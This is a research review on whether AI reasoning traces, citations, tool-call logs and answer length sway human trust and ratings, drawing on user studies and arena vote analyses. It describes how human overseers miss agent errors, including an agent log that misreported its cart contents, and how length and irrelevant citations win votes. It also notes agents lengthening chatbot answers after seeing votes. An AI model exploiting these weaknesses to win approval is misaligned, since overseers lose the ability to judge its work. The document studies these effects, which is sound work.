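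The trace seems to have helped only people who didn't already know the answer. Those who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a trace and 46.7% without one. Those who thought they might solve it with more time gained slightly more, with 61.7% correct with a trace and 47.4% without. People who said they knew the answer immediately did better without a trace (80.0%) than with one (63.6%), though there were presumably few such cases. The councillor with the bus report is more like the people who couldn't solve the problem.

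#### When people find a trace helpful

After judging each answer, people said whether the reasoning trace had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes for 56.5% of the traces. In those cases they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they said no.

The published figures also imply that people accepted about 89% of correct answers and 84% of wrong ones when they found the trace helpful, and about 53% and 22% when they found it unhelpful. They therefore distinguished correct answers from wrong ones mostly when they found the trace unhelpful.

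People were asked whether the trace was helpful after they had judged the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it. The 86.7% figure may therefore partly reflect how accepting an answer affects people's opinions of the trace, so it doesn't establish that a helpful-looking trace stops people from using their judgment.

People were also unreliable judges of what had helped them. They called the one-sided explanations helpful 83.0% of the time, more than any other format. A different model wrote those explanations after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so they couldn't show how R1 reached its answer.

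### Do people notice flawed reasoning?

Visible reasoning can help people spot a wrong answer only if they notice where the reasoning fails. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people. Each person saw a picture with a short moral scenario, an AI's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted flaw.

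People reported an error in 69.0% of the cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3% of those where it included an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those where it left out a necessary step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the cases where the reasoning was sound. By the measure used for the exam problems, their sensitivity was about 1.5 for contradictions and about 0.75 for missing steps.

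This matters in practice because missing steps were also the most common flaw that Park, Deng and colleagues found in the reasoning six models produced on their own. An agent working on the bus report might never consider the cost of charging stations. Every line of its trace could still be true, so the councillor would notice the omission only by thinking of the chargers unprompted.

People's trust in the system closely followed their agreement with its verdict (the correlation was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match). Park, Deng and colleagues conclude that trust mainly reflects this agreement and not the soundness of the reasoning. Trust also depended on soundness, though, averaging 3.23 out of 7 for sound reasoning and 2.22 for reasoning with an invented detail. People seem to have penalized the flaws they saw. Those who spotted a flaw gave an average of 1.99, while those who missed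 one gave 3.12, close to the score for sound reasoning.

The high correlation is also less worrying than it looks. These were moral questions, so people could have an opinion before reading any reasoning, and someone who thinks a verdict is right has some reason to trust the system that reached it. The same correlation would be more worrying in a subject where readers could base their agreement only on the reasoning.

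People also reported errors less often when the reasoning used words such as "definitely" (40.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording), but their trust did not change. These averages appear to include cases with no errors, so some of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, found that flawed reasoning can make people less likely to accept an answer, even a correct one. They showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions. In their published example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning begins by placing Miami in California. Overall, people accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning. It is sensible to doubt a system that places Miami in California, even though here that doubt leads to rejecting a correct answer.

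### Reasoning written for the reader

Models don't produce their reasoning traces for readers, and the traces can be hard to follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that people found DeepSeek R1's traces harder to understand and more mentally demanding than summaries of them or explanations written afterwards. People might make better use of reasoning that was easier to check.

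Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had 80 people each check four AI solutions to math word problems, two of them right and two wrong. One group read ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The other read self-contained steps that stated their goals and premises, and could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on.

| Measure | Written for the reader | Ordinary reasoning |
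|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who caught at least one mistake | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

The gains in usefulness and ease of use were statistically significant, but Schröppel used one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. By a rough calculation, the gain in ease of use would still be significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test, but the gain in usefulness would not. The differences in trust and correct judgments were not significant.

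The last row is the most worrying. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so it isn't firm evidence that the new format made mistakes harder to notice, but nothing in the results suggests that it helped people find them. The new solutions were also about three times as long. People may have rated them higher because they were better organized or because they looked more thorough.

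A larger study found a similar split between how people felt and how well they did. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people solve ten logic problems with help from an AI that got half of them wrong. Seeing a summary of the AI's reasoning with its answers, rather than the answers alone, raised people's trust and made the experience more appealing, but did not improve their scores.

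People who saw full traces scored lower than those who saw only answers. That result is hard to interpret because the traces came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other groups used GPT-5. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models did equally well, but the models' explanations could still have differed. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer, and some people may not have pressed it.

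All three groups greatly overestimated their own scores. Reading a summary can evidently improve someone's opinion of the AI without helping them tell whether the work is right.

### Is any of this an effort effect?

A reasoning trace contains arguments, but it also shows labor and sounds competent. People who accept an answer because the arguments are good are using the trace properly. If they accept it because the trace looks like hard work or reads smoothly, their opinion of the answer is inflated.

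People sometimes read effort into visible reasoning. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit or a difficult feeling. Two of the three groups first saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds. The text stated only good intentions, such as relying on evidence or being empathetic, and gave no reasons for the advice that followed. Still, one person said it felt as if the chatbot "was working for me to solve my problem". Another person, in the group that saw no thinking, complained of "minimal effort".

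The effect on ratings was smaller. Visible thinking that stressed expertise raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100, but neither kind of thinking significantly raised ratings of the chatbot's competence. The five-second wait that came with the thinking may explain part of the rise, since NYU Tandon notes that a short pause can itself suggest deliberation.

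Visible work could also backfire, as on the dating site. The advice was brief and plain, and one person was disappointed because "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". An agent that shows pages of reasoning before a thin report could cause the same disappointment.

#### Does a longer trace persuade more?

If people judge by effort, more reasoning should persuade them more. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) comes closest to testing this. In its experiment, 752 people decided whether to hire job candidates, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Each person saw brief reasoning, extensive reasoning or none. The group with no reasoning watched a spinner labeled "AI is thinking" for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear.

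In half the rounds, people also knew a candidate's score for personality fit, which the AI did not have. Their final decisions in those rounds matched the AI's 77.3% of the time with no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The rise of about 4 points must come from the reasoning text or from watching it appear, because the group shown no reasoning also had to wait and saw a spinner and the word "thinking".

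The extensive version gave three reasons instead of one but added only 0.4 points, which was not a significant difference. This counts against a strong effect of visible effort, and equally against the idea that people were weighing the arguments. But the difference in effort was small. In the published example, the extensive version has roughly three times as many words, and at the experiment's pace of 20 words a second it would appear in about nine seconds instead of three, far less than an agent's 40 minutes.

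Agreeing more with the AI modestly improved people's accuracy when they had the same information as the AI, but it reduced how much they gained from knowing something the AI didn't. Knowing the personality score raised accuracy by 18.2 points among people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points among those who saw brief reasoning, and 15.0 points among those who saw extensive reasoning. Similarly, a councillor who knows that one bus route crosses a weak bridge might give that knowledge too little weight after reading an agent's reasoning trace.

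The formats in the exam experiment also differed in how much labor they showed. People accepted 64.5% of all answers with the full trace and 66.0% with the one-sided explanation, which was at most 250 words long and had none of the false starts and rechecking of a real trace. So a long display of work isn't needed to persuade people. But with summaries, which kept the outline of the argument and removed most of the labor, acceptance fell to 58.5%, close to the 57.3% for the answer alone. An effort effect would produce this drop, but with groups this small, chance could easily explain it.

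Seeing a model's reasoning can also make people doubt its answer. *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of different ways to display reasoning traces, reports that some people became less sure of an answer after seeing the model hesitate and check itself repeatedly. Most of the others said they trusted the answer more because they understood it better. Readers may differ in whether they take rechecking as a sign of diligence or confusion.

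#### Fluent text and confident words

People may also mistake ease of reading for understanding, which psychologists call a fluency effect. Fernandes and colleagues favor this explanation. Their mediation analysis found that people who found the interaction more appealing overestimated their scores more, but it did not find the same role for trust. The analysis has the same weakness as the one on gratitude. The researchers did not control how appealing people found the interaction, and thinking they were doing well may have made people enjoy it more.

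Fluency could explain the results for summaries in that study, but it can't easily explain why full traces raised acceptance of correct answers in the exam experiment, because people find those traces hard to read. The arguments in the traces are a better explanation, since neither smooth prose nor a show of effort should help people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

There is better evidence that sounding competent matters. Sun, Wei and colleagues added one sentence to the end of an AI's reasoning. People accepted 96% of the answers when the sentence expressed certainty, 84% when it expressed doubt, and 91% when no sentence was added. The sentence added almost no visible labor and no argument. It is reasonable to give some weight to a system's confidence if that confidence is a guide to its accuracy, but here the experimenters chose how confident the system sounded.

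The same experiment varied whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when people clicked a button, and found no significant difference. With about 23 people in each group, it could have detected only a large one.

#### What nobody has tested

No study appears to have varied the length of a reasoning trace while keeping its arguments the same, or to have changed only the label "thinking". The closest studies changed something else as well. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment by Göldi and Rietsche in which a brain icon signaled that a chatbot was thinking, and people felt more strongly that it had behaved as they expected. But the chatbot also added phrases such as "I believe", so the icon may not have caused the difference.

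Labels can probably affect ratings of AI in general. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 people chose between a large language model and a smaller one that used less energy. Those who picked the "eco-friendly" model were less satisfied and thought its quality was lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, and people might plausibly expect less from a model that used less energy. But participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

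ChatGPT usually hides its reasoning in a panel that the user can open. An experimenter could easily run a cleaner test by keeping the panel shut, giving everyone the same answer after the same wait, and changing only the line on the panel from "Thought briefly" to "Thought at length". Because participants couldn't read the reasoning, neither good arguments nor fluent prose in it could explain a difference in their ratings.

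## Do more searches, tool calls and citations win higher ratings?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people rate an agent's work higher when they see it make more tool calls. A simple experiment would give everyone the same report, but show some people a log of six searches and others a log of sixty. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that most research on trust in AI has looked at systems that recommend or inform, not systems that act. That may be one reason this hasn't been tested.

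The closest evidence is about citations, which are a visible sign of searching. People tend to trust an answer more when citations are added to it. The general public also votes more often for answers with more citations, but among researchers the number of citations matters little or even counts against an answer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from chatbots and other question-answering systems, and the few studies of agents are small.

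### The same answer with and without citations

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 American adults. They used text from Google's AI search summaries on nine questions, such as whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. Some people saw the text alone, and others saw it with links to references. The links raised people's ratings of the text on a five-item trust score, which included accuracy and completeness, and made them more willing to share it, and broken or invented links had as much effect as real ones.

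Links significantly raised trust on only three of the nine questions (AI and jobs, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation). They raised trust more among people without a college degree and among people who had never worked in technology. People who got links also clicked more and spent longer on the answer, so at least some of them didn't treat a reference as a reason to stop looking.

In March 2024, for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own choosing and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions.

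Answers with one or five citations got higher ratings than answers with none, but five citations did no better than one. This resembles the result from the travel sites, where seeing the search mattered more than the amount of searching. If visible tool calls work the same way, showing sixty searches might raise ratings little more than showing six.

Random citations earned less trust than valid ones, unlike the invented links in Li and Aral's experiment. Perhaps this is because people could hover over a citation to see its web address, and an address about an unrelated subject is easy to spot. But people hovered over citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (about 10%). When they checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, no better than the 7.73 for answers without citations. People who check may already be suspicious, so this doesn't prove that checking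 removed the benefit.

The experiment has two problems. Ding and colleagues treated the roughly 3,000 ratings as independent when they compared the groups, although each person gave ten, so the results look more certain than they are. Answers with citations also took slightly longer to appear, because the site had to search for sources first, and a pause can itself make an answer seem more thoughtful.

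### What voters on Search Arena preferred

Voters on Search Arena tended to prefer answers with more citations. The dataset has about 24,000 conversations, half of them with votes, and both answers in a vote usually had citations. Miroyan and colleagues estimated a Bradley-Terry coefficient of 0.209 for the number of citations, which means that between two equally good systems, an answer with one standard deviation more citations would win about 55% of the time.

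The association was strongest when people asked for analysis. It was not significant when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging, perhaps because they could test the advice themselves.

To find out whether voters cared what the citations contained, Miroyan and colleagues took 780 conversations, about 100 for each of eight kinds of request, and collected more than 20,000 web pages. A Google Gemini model split each answer into claims, matched each claim with the page it cited, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The researchers then counted the citations of each kind in every answer and added the counts to the Bradley-Terry model.

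Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, while the coefficient for contradicting ones was not significant. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from 780 conversations. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two coefficients has a margin of error of at least 0.2, so users may moderately prefer supporting citations.

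The label "irrelevant" is also broad. Among the examples they examined, Miroyan and colleagues found some citations to pages on related subjects and some claims that went slightly beyond what the cited page supported. A voter who opened such a page might still have found it useful. Human experts checked only a subset of the model's labels.

The larger problem is that these are only correlations. Answers that cover more ground tend to have more citations of every kind, including irrelevant ones, so voters could have been responding to the coverage. Longer answers also tended to win, and the coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations don't appear to be adjusted for length. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for differences in the systems' average quality, but not for a system giving an unusually good answer to a particular question.

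Voters seemed to respond to where the citations came from. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media tended to win slightly more often, and answers that cited Wikipedia tended to win slightly less often (a coefficient of −0.071). Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about the news. If so, some voters were judging whether a source suited their question.

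Systems could also win without a long list of citations. The reasoning version of Perplexity's strongest search system cited fewer sources than the version without reasoning, but won 66.6% of its contests compared with 63.7%.

### What researchers preferred

For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site for questions about scientific literature. The site started with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training in the task, and has collected more than 20,000 votes. For each question, both systems received the same 30 extracts from papers, so a system with more citations had cited more of the extracts, or cited them more often, but had not searched more.

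The table compares the two sites. Each percentage is the chance that an answer with one standard deviation more of the feature beats an answer from an equally good system, assuming both teams scaled the features in the usual way.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| More supporting citations | 0.285 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
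| More irrelevant citations | 0.273 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), including contradicting ones |
| More contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |

The number of citations made almost no difference to the researchers' votes. They favored answers whose citations supported the claims and marked down answers whose citations didn't (−0.154). However, Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in a single category. If the contradicting citations caused most of the penalty, researchers may be more tolerant of irrelevant ones than this figure suggests.

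#### More sources or more repetition?

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes using a mixed-effects model. This is a regression in which the baseline and the effect of each feature can vary between groups, such as academic subjects or pairs of AI systems. The model jointly estimated the effects of the number, variety and age of an answer's citations, the answer's length, and how much of its content the other answer lacked.

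With other features held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more citations was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to win (margin of error 1.8). One standard deviation more variety made an answer 1.8 points more likely to win (margin of error 1.7), an effect barely distinguishable from zero.

It would be easy to conclude that researchers dislike long reference lists, but the definition of variety points to something else. Hou and colleagues measured it with a formula from information theory:

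variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i, and the sum runs over all its sources. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and it still scores 2 if it cites each of them twice. An answer that cites eight papers once each scores 3.

Holding variety constant therefore means comparing answers that spread their citations about equally widely. Among those, the answer with more citations will often cite the same papers repeatedly, which researchers may find distracting or see as padding. On these estimates, an answer one standard deviation higher on both number and variety of citations would lose only about 1.8 points.

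This may also be why Zhao and colleagues found a slightly positive coefficient in votes from the same site. Number and variety probably tend to rise together, so in an analysis that doesn't separate them, the benefit of variety could hide the negative effect of repetition.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a much smaller set of 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, in which people with PhD-level training judged answers to scholarly questions. More citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 6.5 points, and more variety raised it by 11.7. Numbered citations that didn't match the reference list lowered it by 10.1 points. With so few comparisons, the true negative effect of more citations could be close to zero.

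AI judges differed from the researchers and from one another. On the SciArena comparisons, all four judges that Hou and colleagues tested favored variety more strongly than the researchers did, but the effect of citation count ranged from not significant to a 12.8-point penalty. In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues, the best AI judge agreed with the researchers 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

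#### Why the two groups differ

Expertise is an obvious explanation. A researcher who knows a cited paper well may see without opening it that it doesn't support the claim. The self-declared art experts who judged the paintings had no such way to check the stated hours.

Researchers could also consult the cited papers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the citations on Search Arena were clickable too. The researchers may have had more reason to check them, since they had trained for the task, whereas visitors to Search Arena could vote at any point in the conversation. If those visitors behaved like the participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, they did not check most citations.

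Statistical controls can help explain why Hou and colleagues found a penalty for more citations, but not why the simple coefficient was 0.209 on one site and 0.039 on the other. The two teams estimated these coefficients by adding citation features to a Bradley-Terry model.

How the sites handled searching may matter as much as who voted. On Search Arena, each system ran its own searches, so a good search could produce both a better answer and more citations. Even voters who never looked at the citations would tend to choose answers with more of them. SciArena largely removed that link by giving both systems the same extracts. Both sets of votes are public, so someone could apply the controls that Hou and colleagues used to the Search Arena votes and see how much of the 0.209 remains.

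### How people judge an agent's steps

Unlike citations, the steps an agent displays are separate from its answer. Commercial products often show these steps in so little detail that the display is mainly an effort cue. In interviews for *InterDeepResearch* (2026), one user of OpenAI's Deep Research said they could see that the agent was searching for a topic and then reading a web page, but not much more.

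*Deep Research Comparator* (2025) describes a site that showed two agents' steps side by side as they worked on the same question, followed by their reports. Seventeen students and industry researchers voted for the better report on 176 questions, and could also give any step a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| Agent | Score for reports | Approval of steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | 1135 | 74.7% |
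| Perplexity Deep Research | 1087 | 90.7% |
| Simple DeepResearch | 1000 | 90.3% |

The agent with the highest-ranked reports received the lowest approval for its steps. It runs several lines of research in parallel, and the site's team thinks this made its step messages look disordered and often too vague to be useful. The team's own basic agent, Simple DeepResearch, had the lowest-ranked reports, but its steps, which showed its reasoning along with each action, got much higher approval.

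The ranking of the reports is uncertain. If the scores are on the usual Elo scale, GPT Researcher would beat Perplexity's agent about 57% of the time. With only about 59 questions for each pair of agents, chance could easily produce that lead. The gap in step approval is larger and comes from nearly 1,300 votes, although the same 17 people cast them.

So people can dislike how an agent's work looks and still prefer the result. The steps may still have influenced the votes for reports, because everyone could see them, and GPT Researcher might have won by more if they had been hidden. The thumbs also measured how people felt about each message, not whether more messages made the agent seem better.

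#### Accepting an answer because the process looks reasonable

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied whether seeing an agent's steps helps people find its mistakes. Its three studies, of 12 people each, used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that can use a web browser, run code and work with files. The system shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

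In the first study, employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once, such as comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, 16 of 31 ended with a wrong result. One person ordering a pizza with side dishes read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. The researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors, and people were dividing their attention, so the failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the study does show that people can miss mistakes even with a detailed record in front of them.

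In the second study, people used one of three kinds of summary to judge whether an agent had answered a question correctly. They found the most errors with a summary that set out the requirements the answer had to meet, fewer with one built around citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People's liking for the summaries followed the same order.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A councillor could make a similar mistake with the bus report. After seeing that the agent had searched for bus prices, opened the operator's accounts and run a calculation, the councillor might conclude that the total must be right, even though the agent had copied one figure incorrectly. The process would be reasonable, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had carried out each step properly.

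This isn't clearly an effort effect, because a sensible plan is some evidence of a good answer and nobody varied how much work the agent appeared to do. The flowchart's low popularity also counts against the idea that people simply enjoy seeing more of the process.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (by about 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy barely improved (by 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (by 0.85). These figures are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants, but together they are worrying, because a display that people find easier to use could make them more confident in a wrong answer.

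Showing the evidence next to each claim may have a different effect. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of AI answers to questions about research papers, 26 people used both an ordinary interface and one that matched the claims in an answer with evidence from the papers. They trusted the AI 0.44 standard deviations less when they could see the evidence, but they relied on its answers about as much and were about as confident.

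## Do people read length as a sign of hard work?

People often prefer longer AI answers, but no study appears to have shown that this is because they think longer answers took more work. They may also prefer them because longer answers contain more information, sound more expert or are too tiresome to check. Nearly all the evidence comes from chatbots and similar question-answering systems, not from the long reports and code that agents produce.

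### Longer explanations and confidence

The best experiment on length is in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). In the part that varied length, 179 people each saw 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or GPT-4o.

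Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long ones had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. With no explanation, people saw only a sentence of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The researchers also varied whether the model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, which made nine versions.

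People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 25 for the difference between long and short explanations, and over 100 for the difference between short explanations and bare statements. A Bayes factor of 25 means that the data are 25 times more probable if there is a difference than if there isn't, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is.

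The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one wrong answer chosen at random, the average participant would have been more confident in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare statements. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data are about four times more probable if there is no real difference than if there is one.

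Stating confidence that matched the model's own internal estimate helped more than length did. When the researchers looked only at cases where the two matched, the same figure rose to between 65% and 69%, from 59% or 60% with the models' ordinary explanations.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of length, because the researchers asked the models for short and long explanations separately instead of padding the short ones, so the contents differed too. In one published example, a short explanation expresses doubt that the answer is A, then concludes that the correct answer is D. Readers would have good reason to trust that explanation less, regardless of its length.

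Steyvers and colleagues think people read shallowly and used length as a cue. They did not ask participants how hard the model seemed to have worked, so participants may have taken length as a sign of effort, knowledge or something vaguer. They also cite an experiment on academic peer reviews, in which readers found longer reviews more persuasive even when the extra text added no information. This suggests that people don't like length only for its content.

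### Length in public votes

Arena votes show a similar pattern on a larger scale, though only as correlations. The table gives the Bradley-Terry coefficient for length in five arenas. The last column gives the chance that, when two systems are equally good, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins.

| Arena | Date | Length coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | August 2024 | 0.249 | 56% |
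| VisionArena | December 2024 | 0.27 | 57% |
| Search Arena | March to May 2025 | 0.334 | 58% |
| Search Arena, factual questions only | March to May 2025 | 0.156 | 54% |
| SciArena | Up to January 2026 | 0.141 | 54% |
| RSI Arena, first round | October 2026 | 0.169 | 54% |
| RSI Arena, second round | October 2026 | 0.394 | 60% |

The oldest figure comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which studied the general-purpose site that later hosted Search Arena. LMSYS measured the difference in length relative to the lengths of the two answers, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. Adjusting for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th. Zhao and colleagues compare their own coefficient with the one from *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images.

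The table's figures aren't directly comparable across sites, so they don't show which group of voters is most easily fooled. A standard deviation of length isn't the same amount of text on every site. SciArena also stripped the formatting from its answers. The Chatbot Arena and RSI Arena figures adjust for formatting, but the Search Arena figure doesn't appear to.

#### What the 2026 votes add

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model. People, some of them at a research conference on language models, then voted between the chatbots. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share was 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

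The coefficient of 0.169 indicates a much weaker preference for length than the 72% figure does, because the lowest-rated chatbots often gave short answers and because lists and bold text account for some of the preference. Its margin of error includes zero. The second-round coefficient is clearly above zero, but the difference between the rounds could be chance.

Between rounds, the agents received the votes on their own chatbots and trained them further. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had come last, with a median answer length of 61 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Its median rose to 508, and its rating went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's own version of the model to 35 behind, even after adjusting for length and formatting. But the median for the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra fell from 519 tokens to 305, and its rating stayed level with NVIDIA's. Very short answers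 seem to lose votes, but above some length, a chatbot can shorten its answers without losing votes.

The French arena compar:IA fits this pattern. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, estimated the effect of length together with formatting and vocabulary in about 127,000 votes. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation more length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, which would take an even contest to about 59%. Among longer answers the figure was 6.3%, or about 51.5%. (These figures aren't comparable with the table, because the analysis used the plain difference in tokens. An extra 200 tokens is also a bigger change to a short answer than to a long one, which may explain part of the contrast.)

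SciArena's researchers may prefer longer answers because of their content rather than their length. In the reanalysis by Hou and colleagues, which adjusted for content and citations, a longer answer was 1.2 points less likely to win, but this effect was not statistically significant. An answer with more content of its own was 4.2 points more likely to win.

Their smaller dataset, ResearchQA, shows the opposite pattern, with longer answers 21.4 points more likely to win. But all its comparisons are between the same two models. If one of them wrote longer answers and was also better for some other reason, its wins would look like an effect of length.

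### Four reasons to prefer 400 lines to 20

Suppose two coding agents fix the same bug. One changes 20 lines. The other makes the same change but delivers 400 lines, including several extra files, and a long summary. Both fixes are correct, and a rater prefers the second. The rater's vote alone can't tell us why, but an experimenter could find out by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible reason | What the rater would need to know | What this reason alone predicts |
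|---|---|---|
| More useful content | What the extra 380 lines do | Useful tests win votes, and the same amount of filler doesn't |
| Apparent effort | How much work each version took | The preference reverses if the short version took longer to produce |
| Apparent expertise | How good each agent usually is | The preference fades if both agents have the same known track record |
| Cost of checking | Whether either version hides a mistake | Length helps a faulty fix more than a correct one |

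The first reason has the most evidence. The SciArena reanalysis supports it, as does the lower coefficient for factual questions, where a paragraph of background adds little to a date or a name. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), where length carried the most weight in people's ratings of AI responses, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who tended to ask for shorter responses also rewarded length less, so at least some of the preference for length looks genuine.

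Still, people can prefer answers that serve them less well. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning AI answers about clinical cases were systematically longer and tended to score worse on safety-critical qualities. The SciArena reanalysis also counts anything the other answer lacks as "more content", even an irrelevant digression.

There is almost no direct evidence that people read length as a sign of effort. The experiments on paintings and student talks make it plausible, but those raters were told how many hours the work took, whereas a reader of a long answer has to infer the effort from the text. Anyone who has watched a chatbot produce a page in a few seconds has good reason not to make that inference. The cleanest test would keep both sets of files unchanged and tell some raters that a template had generated the extra 380 lines instantly, and others that the agent had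 written each line for this bug.

Expertise is easy to confuse with effort because a long answer can suggest either, but a short answer can also show expertise. On compar:IA, more varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, about twice the figure for length in the same analysis. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 SciArena votes involving OpenAI's o3, then the top model, and listed precise technical terms among o3's strengths. But technical terms can make an answer more exact as well as more impressive, so neither result shows whether voters preferred answers for sounding expert or for being right.

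The last reason is that people don't finish reading long work. A rater might find a mistake in 20 lines but stop at line 150 of 400 and assume the rest is fine. This would make long work look better only if it contained a mistake. The experiment on explanations is weak evidence against this, since long explanations didn't clearly make people worse at spotting wrong answers. But most participants didn't know enough to check the multiple-choice answers, however long the explanation was. People could check the math solutions written for the reader, which were longer, and fewer of them caught a mistake in that format, though the difference could be due to chance.

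These reasons can also combine. A rater might skim the 400 lines because they are tiresome to check, and then judge them by the effort or expertise they seem to reflect.

### When length counts against the work

The effort of checking work can also lower its rating. A programmer who has to maintain the code may resent the 380 extra lines, while someone voting on a website can ignore them. People at work are more often in the programmer's position, and their complaints about AI-made work are quite unlike the arena results.

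In September 2025, Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford popularized the word "workslop" in *Harvard Business Review* for AI-made work that looks polished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of the 1,150 full-time US employees they surveyed, 40% said they had received some in the past month. Recipients reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each instance. About half thought the sender was less creative, capable and reliable than before, 42% less trustworthy, and 37% less intelligent.

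The survey can't show how common such reactions are to long AI-made work in general. Respondents recalled work that fit a description of bad work, so the survey left out any long AI-made documents they had found useful or hadn't recognized as AI-made. It also didn't isolate length, since a two-line email can be workslop too. The hours are recipients' own estimates, and BetterUp sells services to employers who worry about problems like this.

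Even so, the drop in respect for the sender suggests that people still care about effort. They seem to resent a colleague who saved time by leaving them to work out what the document means. If so, the effort heuristic is still operating, but people no longer take a document's length as a sign of effort. If the councillor forwards a 40-page bus report without reading it, colleagues who realize this may think less of the councillor, even if the same 40 pages from a human analyst would have impressed them.

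Readers probably stop taking length as a sign of effort when they believe the text was easy to produce. That belief should spread as more people use AI to write and learn that ten extra pages take one more request. Yet the largest coefficient in the table came from the second round of RSI Arena, in October 2026, where voters knew they were judging chatbots. Those voters may still have taken length for effort, but more likely they liked longer answers for some other reason.

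The difference may also come from when people judge. An arena visitor votes soon after the answer appears, while an employee who complains of workslop has already tried to use it. The same reader could therefore prefer a longer answer at first and a shorter one later. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking people to rate an answer on first reading and again after relying on it.

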